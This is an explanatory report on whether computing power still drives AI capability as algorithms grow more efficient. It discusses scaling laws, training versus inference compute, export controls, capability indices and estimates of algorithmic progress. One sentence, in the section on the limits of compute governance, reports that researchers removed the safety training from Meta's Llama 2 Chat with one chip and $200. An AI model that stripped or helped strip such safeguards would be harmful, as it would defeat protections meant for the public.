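# Whether compute is still the main source of power in AI as algorithms grow more efficient

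## What does it mean to say that compute is the source of AI power?

Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on. It can mean a stock of chips or the number of arithmetic steps they perform, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely sold H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of today's AI policy rests on the belief that whoever controls these chips controls AI. That belief is now in dispute because better algorithms allow AI systems to reach the same ability with fewer chips.

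AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute makes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Experiment compute goes into trials that show which designs and data are worth scaling up before a company commits to a large training run. Inference compute runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Epoch AI found that final training runs make up a small share of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Inference is also a large expense. By Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

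Chips alone can't produce an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists two other technical inputs, data and algorithms, along with the people who put all three to work. Its example of what people contribute is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Transformer's inventors had roughly the same amounts of data and compute as earlier researchers, but they also had the idea for the design. Money buys chips and data and pays salaries, and access to users brings in revenue to buy more chips.

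### One premise, two camps

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should consider steering AI through its hardware, and their case has two halves. The first is that compute matters: the amount behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew some 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The second is that compute is unusually easy to control, for four reasons:

- It is detectable. Developers gather chips by the tens of thousands in data centres that can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.
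- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, and has no comparable way to measure talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. A single company manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

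People who want to keep chips from China rely on the same argument, usually with more confidence. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, the most capable of their day. Talent, data and algorithms also matter, it says, but "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". In its account, Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, and lack only the chips and the money to buy them. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also proposes compute as the main measure of the contest, and estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips to China's 4.6 million by the end of 2025. It warns that such totals can mislead, because a country may do well with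 fewer chips if it can concentrate enough of them in one place.

The US government acted on this reasoning in November 2026. A new Commerce Department rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres, according to *Recursive Self-Denial* by the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of this rule and related controls would widen the American lead in compute from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027.

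Advocates of spreading compute share this premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, describe compute as a "fundamental currency" that helps determine who can take part in AI development. The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, calls control over it a tool of domination. She cites reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. She would give the big owners, including Meta, the kind of duties that American law has long placed on telecommunications and cable companies: equal access, some capacity set aside for public use, and disclosure of who gets the rest. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a research commons with frontier-scale compute, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining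 a private laboratory.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until late 2026, made a commercial version of this argument when he said that selling chips to China would keep the country dependent on American compute. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wants everybody to have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, but he also wants the United States to keep withholding chips from foreign rivals. Goodman objects that Zuckerberg would share the models but keep the data centres.

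Some analysts reject the premise that compute is the source of AI power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to view chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around export controls, developers gain more and more from efficient algorithms (the main example is the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek), and a country also needs to use AI widely to benefit from it.

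Sastry and colleagues anticipated part of this, listing algorithmic progress and small specialised models among the limits of their own proposal. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given ability every year. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 took. Any control aimed at giant data centres would miss a model that was good at designing pathogens but took that little compute to train. Changes made after training can take even less compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model whose parameters were public, with one chip and $200.

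### From compute to capability

The link between compute and ability rests on a regularity called a scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no model could foresee every word. The remainder, the reducible loss L, falls as training compute C grows. In its simplest form the law is

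L = A · C^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements.

A curve of this shape is a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces the reducible loss by the same percentage. If α is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. The next doubling brings another 3.4% fall but takes twice as many additional operations as the first. Halving the reducible loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. Extra compute therefore always helps, but large improvements from compute alone always require enormous increases in it. A developer with ten times a rival's compute ends up with a reducible loss about 11% lower, whether they own thousands of chips or millions.

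The practical effect of an 11% difference is a separate question. Sastry and colleagues caution that scaling laws predict loss more reliably than performance on particular tasks, which can improve suddenly.

Compute is also only one of the things that lower the loss. Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute that a given capability requires, and Epoch AI calls this reduction software progress. If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain E is 3, and a developer who adopts it can train as though it had three times the chips. The product E · C is effective compute, and with it the law becomes

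L = A · (E · C)^(−α)

Here a tenfold gain in efficiency increases effective compute as much as having ten times the chips. If every developer adopts the method behind it, E rises for all of them by the same factor and the balance of power doesn't change. If one developer keeps the method secret, that developer gains on the others without adding chips. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta describes an extreme case, in which an AI system improves its own efficiency until each gigawatt yields a hundred times as much. If that system had 2% of the world's chips and no one else had the improvement, it would have about twice the effective compute of everybody else combined.

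Using a single multiplier E simplifies the picture in two ways. It assumes that a method helps small and large training runs in the same proportion, but some methods help larger runs more. Epoch AI calls these scale-dependent innovations, and they favour whoever already has the most compute. The formula also treats E and C as independent. Anthropic argues that they are not, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which take chips, so a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms. Chatham House sees nearly the opposite effect, with the shortage of chips pushing Chinese developers to adapt. Much of the dispute over compute is about which of these effects is larger.

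Loss is an awkward yardstick for comparing models from different companies, which train on different data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) suits that purpose better. It merges a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number, with a statistical method from education that allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability K, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the model's expected score is

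score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − D)))

A model whose capability score (ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. The zero point and units of the ECI are arbitrary, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

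The ECI is calculated only from benchmark scores, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about compute. That makes it a fair way to measure how compute affects capability. One weakness is that developers can tune their models to the benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. Those models may be further behind the frontier than their scores indicate.

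### Necessary, sufficient or scarcest

"Compute is the source of AI power" can mean at least three things. The first is that compute is necessary, so nobody gets a capable model without a good deal of it. The second is that compute is sufficient, so whoever has enough of it will get the capability, because the other inputs are easy to get. The third is that compute is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most, given the present supply of the others.

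Compute is necessary for training AI, but it is not sufficient, and it is not always the binding constraint. Imagine a laboratory with 100,000 chips and 20 researchers, each able to plan enough work for 2,000 chips. Together they can use only 40,000 chips, so 60,000 sit idle. Another 10,000 chips would add nothing, but five more researchers would put 10,000 of the idle ones to work. Compute is the binding constraint in a second laboratory, which has 10,000 chips and 200 researchers who could keep 400,000 busy. Hiring more researchers there would only lengthen the queue for chips.

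Real laboratories are less rigid, because spare chips allow bigger trials and spare researchers find ways to need fewer chips. Most of the time, both inputs add something and the question is which adds more. But some companies do seem to have chips to spare. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents out part of its data centre capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. It would presumably have kept those chips if they had been worth more to its own researchers.

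The input that most limits a company can also change. A company with plenty of cash but too few chips can buy chips until it runs short of something else. Export controls take that option away from Chinese companies, which is one reason compute could be the scarcest input in China but not in the United States.

The case for restricting compute and the case for distributing it depend on different claims. Restriction can work if compute is necessary, the amount needed is too large to hide, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. Under those conditions, a government can stop a project by withholding chips, no matter how many brilliant researchers the project has. Distribution requires more, because ten thousand chips give a university power only if it also has, or can attract, the people and data to go with them. Advocates of distribution mostly recognize this. Konwinski would equip his commons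 with leading models, top researchers and operational support as well as chips, and Davies and Vipra warn that public spending on compute can entrench the companies that already dominate the market. Anthropic claims that compute is necessary for everyone and the binding constraint for China, but it doesn't call compute sufficient, since it also counts talent, energy and data as requirements.

### Four kinds of power

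"Power", like "source", is ambiguous. It can mean ranking first by having the best model. If algorithms improve equally for everybody, the developer with the most compute stays in front. Sastry and colleagues rely on this to answer the objection that efficiency makes compute less important. They argue that the cost of any fixed ability falls, but a few large developers stay at the top of the field as long as scaling keeps improving models. According to Rhodium Group, some people care so much about rank because they expect AI that builds its own successors to give the frontrunner a decisive lead.

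Some capabilities are dangerous regardless of how a model ranks against others. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, would be as dangerous ranked fiftieth as ranked first. Software progress reduces the compute needed to reach such a capability, so each year it weakens chip controls and laws that attach duties to a fixed amount of training compute.

A third kind of power is the ability to run models in large numbers. Copying a model takes almost no compute, but running a million copies takes a million times as much inference compute as running one. Zuckerberg argues that the police and the military will have more compute than criminals, and so can stay ahead of criminals who have the same model. Inference was already the larger use of AI hardware some years ago. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates that it made up 60% of machine-learning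 energy use at Google between 2019 and 2021 and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business.

Power in AI also comes from having customers. A company needs chips to serve users, but companies with more chips don't necessarily have more customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, whose ChatGPT set off the AI boom, used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Chip owners may also have power over the companies with customers. Brookings warns that whoever controls access to computing power can determine whose models compete and reach the public.

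A country short of chips might therefore lack the best model but still have a dangerous one, or have a billion users it can serve only slowly. Each of the four kinds of power needs a separate test of whether compute is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether it is the binding constraint.

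## Does more compute still buy more capable models?

Developers can use compute to make a model more capable at three stages. In pre-training, which has traditionally taken the most compute, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Once the model is in use, the developer can let it reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. Pre-training and reinforcement learning use compute once, while longer reasoning uses more compute on every question.

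### Pre-training

To measure the return to pre-training, a developer has to keep the method fixed and change only the compute. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports such a test in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained four models with one recipe, on roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and measured how well each predicted unseen text. The loss on mathematical reasoning, in bits per byte of text, fell from 0.890 to 0.770, 0.647 and then 0.587. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by between 9% and 16%, and the last increase cut it least. Magic reported these figures about its own work, and its largest run was about a hundredth the size of frontier runs.

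Models that one developer releases on the same day also show how capability changes with size. They share most of their data and methods, so they differ mainly in size and the compute that goes with it. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes in July 2024, and Epoch AI gives them ECI scores of 115 (8 billion parameters), 125 (70 billion) and 129 (405 billion). Scores also rise with size across the six Qwen2.5-Coder models that the Chinese company Alibaba released that September, from 87 to 119. Returns diminish, however. In the Llama family, making the model nearly nine times larger added ten points, and making it nearly six times larger again added three and a half. A larger model does not always score higher. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small, and the small one scored slightly higher, although the margins of error overlap.

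GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the best-known test at the frontier of whether more compute still helps, and many people thought it failed. OpenAI announced its retirement within two months. The previous autumn, Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* had relayed reports that the model, then code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used the Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored on or above that trend. GPT-4.5 looked weak because OpenAI had spent the previous two years releasing smaller models that matched or beat GPT-4 through better data and post-training (all the training that follows pre-training).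 However, GPT-4.5 also benefited from some of those methods, so its compute doesn't explain the whole gain.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 90% has a loss of 0.11. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the steady fall in OpenAI's curve as proof that pre-training has not plateaued. Anthropic replied in December with its own curve, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. Both companies plotted loss against date rather than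 compute, so the curves show that pre-training keeps improving but not how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Raschka therefore wants to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until late 2024, most language models took about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. That changed in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models let developers match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

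The gains for each unit of compute were very large at first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest MATH benchmark problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would hardly have raised the scores. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain whether o1 started from GPT-4o, and part of its improvement came from reasoning for longer when it answered. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

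These returns were high partly because developers started from so little. Tripling a $2 million budget costs another $4 million, whereas tripling a $200 million budget costs another $400 million. According to Epoch AI, compute for reinforcement learning grew about tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at 1% of the pre-training budget, two tenfold increases make it equal to pre-training, and scaling it further is no longer cheap. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year. tmychow points out that reinforcement learning also works much better on a model that has had more pre-training, so it can't replace pre-training altogether.

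Models also answer more accurately when they reason for longer. On problems from a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1's accuracy rose in roughly equal steps each time OpenAI multiplied the compute behind each answer by the same factor. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which spend more compute on an answer than the standard versions, give a rough measure of the gain across many tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points higher on the ECI than the standard models released on the same days. The frontier has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so the extra reasoning was worth between six and eleven weeks of progress. Longer reasoning is also expensive if many people use it, and tmychow argues that at some point it becomes cheaper to pre-train a larger model that needs fewer steps to reach an answer.

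### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has made the best-known case against relying on scale. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, an older model from Abu Dhabi with 180 billion parameters. Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found that such results were part of a systematic trend. She credits techniques that need little training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions,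 training it on another model's outputs, or letting it look up documents.

ECI scores narrowly support Hooker's comparison of Llama and Falcon. The small Llama 3 scored 116 and Falcon 112, with overlapping margins of error. But Falcon came out in September 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024. Seven months of better data and methods had allowed a small model to pass an older, larger one. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same day as the small one, and with the same advantages it scored 123. Hooker's comparisons are good evidence of software progress, but they don't show that more compute had stopped improving models at any given date.

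Counting parameters also exaggerates the difference in compute. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes as much compute as one with 80 billion trained on 2 trillion. Developers had been making models smaller and training them for longer, as the newsletter AI Snake Oil observed. One alternative to scale that Hooker recommends, using more compute when the model runs, also requires chips.

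Comparisons between models released at about the same time fit the case for scale less well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three days before GPT-4.5 and used an estimated one-seventh of the training compute, yet it scored four points higher on the ECI, a gap larger than the margins of error. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had more pre-training than any earlier model but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One explanation is that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms and tried to compensate with more chips. These cases count against the claim that compute is sufficient, but they are weak evidence on whether more of it helps, since xAI would presumably have got a worse model from fewer chips.

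### Steady gains at exponential cost

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that more compute improves models but objects to how much compute each improvement takes. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the straight lines in AI companies' charts usually depend on a logarithmic axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the compute. Equal gains in o1's accuracy took exponentially growing amounts of compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, for improvements that were noticeable but seem modest relative to the increase in compute.

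Ord puts the same point mathematically. OpenAI's measurements in 2020 gave the scaling law an exponent of about 0.05, at which halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If a model's accuracy a is defined as 1 divided by its loss, the training compute C that it needs is

C = k · a^20

where k is a constant. Computer scientists seldom regard a problem as practical to solve if its cost grows with even the fourth or fifth power of what they want. Later research, Ord adds, found a curve that was worse than a power law.

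In a more practical example from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. By the same calculation, a budget of $1 billion would raise the share to about 80%, and $1 trillion would raise it to only 90%. The best systems had already beaten those figures when CSET published them, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

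Everyone in this dispute accepts the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much a small gain is worth. It can be worth a great deal. Suppose an AI agent must complete 100 independent steps in a row and can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it finishes the task 13% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, so one percentage point nearly triples the amount of finished work. CSET notes that a small improvement may be enough to unlock a valuable or dangerous capability. Ord also acknowledges, against his own argument, that the money a system earns could grow much faster than its technical scores, and perhaps faster than its cost.

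Ord's objection is therefore a better argument that adding compute is inefficient than that compute confers little power. If financial returns grow faster than costs, he expects a few companies to each invest as much as they can. High costs also keep others out, because a poorer rival would have to multiply its budget to close even a small gap with chips alone.

### Training compute and the frontier since 2024

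Capabilities have recently improved faster. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend line had pointed to about 168. That comparison is rough because Epoch AI had just moved the index to a new statistical model, which appears in its *Our latest work*.

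Growth in training compute did not speed up in the same way. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. In its study of software progress, Epoch AI says that capabilities had improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and it suspects that better data was the main reason. The table lists outside estimates of training compute alongside ECI scores.

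| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | above 10^26 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2.5 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | unpublished; OpenAI's largest run | 169 |

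Most of these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI bases its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which could correspond to anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The table omits the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Epoch AI estimated its compute from its benchmark scores, and using that figure to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

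GPT-5 is the clearest example of capability rising without more training compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 and was still better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and lacked the time and data to do as much on a larger one under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of that paid for experiments, which don't count towards the compute used in the final training run.

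A shortage of chips was another reason for the pause. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have meant a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have occupied at least 200,000 of those chips for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. So the slow growth of training runs in 2025 doesn't prove that developers had stopped wanting larger ones. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

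Anthropic reached a similar level in a different way. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models of that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including models that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. Outsiders had expected much larger runs. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* included a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, thirteen times the upper bound McCandlish gave for most models. He did not give figures for individual models, so Mythos 5 could be an exception. Anthropic had a policy reason to publish this. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models, and the company had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

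Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, thinks that pre-training loss now indicates a model's ability much better than training compute does. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 on OpenAI's own test, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. 机器之心 reports that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster from the start of 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the ECI.

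The usual count of training compute leaves out a good deal of work. It typically covers pre-training and post-training of the final model, but may omit the compute used for a larger model that the final one learned from, for separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, or for generating artificial training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Kaplan believes that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without running a training job above 10^26 FLOP, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. More compute still brings more capability, but the size of the final training run is no longer a reliable measure of how much. Ranking OpenAI's 2025 models by the size of that run would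 put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5.

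## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Researchers express savings like the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as a yearly rate. At a rate of 3, a capability that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train last year takes 3 × 10^24 this year. In a 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI guessed that the rate is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. After three years, a rate of 2 would cut the compute needed to an eighth of today's, while a rate of 50 would cut it to 1/125,000.

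### Two ways to measure the rate

The more direct method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute needed to reach it. A researcher picks a benchmark score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that took less training compute than every model before it. The slope of a line fitted to these models, with compute on a logarithmic axis, gives the rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level, and 57-fold a year in an average across levels that gave more weight to the better-documented ones.

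As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and performed better. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 40 a year. However, the newer model costs more to use because it generates far more text for each answer.

The other method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that later work cites most often. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with results on standard tests of text prediction. They began with a scaling law that treats the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately, and let the value of each grow with time:

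L = A / (N · e^(gt))^α + B / (D · e^(ht))^β

Here L is the reducible loss, t is the number of years since a starting date, and A, B, α and β are constants. The rates g and h measure how quickly better methods get more out of each parameter and each token. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. In the best fit, it halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly 3 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months, or yearly factors of 5.3 down to 1.8.

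That estimate covers pre-training only. Extended over 2014 to 2023, it implies that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than software did. Ho and colleagues did not see a saving that large anywhere in their data, and they cautioned that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by adopting every modern method.

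Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability scores instead of loss. The scores come from the statistical method behind the ECI, in different units. Their equation is

K = m · ln C + b

where K is capability, C is training compute, m is the gain in capability from more compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated m by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

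The result depends heavily on m. Llama 2 gives an m of 0.20 and a rate of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a rate of 20. This method attributes more of the historical improvement to software when extra compute seems to add less capability.

### Estimates from 1.1 to 300

The pre-training studies in Epoch AI's review have central estimates mostly between 3 and 20 for the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, with error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4 in 2025.

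Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much new methods improve the best models at a given amount of compute, may be slower, because followers know that the goal is attainable and can train on the leaders' outputs. But this kind of training, called distillation, doesn't obviously explain the difference between the estimates. When Ho and colleagues put distilled models back into their 2025 analysis, the rate went from 6 to 5.

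*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower estimate of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli pools four estimates, but the main one is for the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which need not fall as fast as the compute needed to train it.

Epoch AI also compared two OpenAI models that took the same training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Based on how scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by 2 to 5 each year, or by about 30 to 3,000 over five years. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and may have learned from a larger model.

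Epoch AI's guess of 10 is higher than this check suggests, partly because it is meant to include progress in post-training. The compute needed probably falls severalfold each year, and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate. Policy documents still quote quite different ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60.

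### Why the numbers are weak

Nobody observes software progress directly, so researchers usually calculate it as the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. Any error in measuring a model's compute or capability therefore becomes an error in the estimate of software progress.

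Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so estimates of it are likely to contain mistakes. Each of Scher's trend lines is based on only two to eight models. The lines for the four lowest capability levels start with GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 had passed the lowest level months earlier, presumably with less compute. No estimate of GPT-3.5's compute was available, so the line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply.

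A short interval between two models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would amount to a 244-million-fold fall in a year (5^12). For one capability level, Scher's trend line starts with Grok 3 and shows a 30,000-fold yearly fall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week after its release with much less compute. A commenter objected that such wasteful models accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the average yearly reduction dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong, but still considered the method unreliable. They made similar forecasts for the following year, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and the commenter a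 13-fold fall.

The estimate depends just as much on which models are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that the compute needed for a low score on a knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers over roughly two years. Including small developers raised the figure to nearly 8,000-fold.

Benchmarks also cause errors. Models reach top scores on most tests within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Tuning models to the tests makes newer ones look more efficient than they are in everyday work. Scher's index leans towards tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for those in 2023.

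The 2024 equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods on any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can distort the estimated rate of progress. Suppose Anthropic's methods are so good that it can beat xAI with a modest amount of data, and it sees no reason to use more. Data will then seem to matter less than it does, and a researcher who fits the equation will attribute too much of the improvement over the years to software. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the researcher will attribute too little to software. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

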